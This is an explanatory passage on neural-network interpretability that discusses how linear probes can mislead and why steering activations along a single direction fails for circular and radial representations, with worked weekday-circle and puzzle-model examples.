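A successful linear probe can also be misleading. A linear regression on the activations after the first layer predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, although the counts lie on a twisting curve. A researcher who relied on that result alone might have steered along the probe's direction and pushed the activations off the curve. Lee and colleagues warn more generally that studies which assume linearity without testing alternatives can't rule out that a non-linear method would have found more.

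Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why steering with a single dictionary direction is often unreliable. On the flat weekday circle, for example, trying to change Thursday to Monday by adding the Monday direction, at a strength equal to the circle's radius, gives a vector that points midway between Tuesday and Wednesday and is less than half the usual length. Doubling the strength brings the result closer to Monday than to any other day, but it is still 22 degrees off and 18 per cent too far from the centre. Subtracting Thursday's vector before adding Monday's gives exactly Monday. Gurnee and colleagues used the same method to change the character count.

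For a radial code, no single vector steers every input correctly. In the earlier illustration of the puzzle model, sentences that mention a country are at 1 or −1 on the food axis, and the others are at 3 or −3. Adding −2 moves a sentence from 3 to 1, where the model treats it as mentioning a country. The same vector moves a sentence from −3 to −5, further from the country region. To steer all the sentences, the solver had to move each one along its own line towards the centre.
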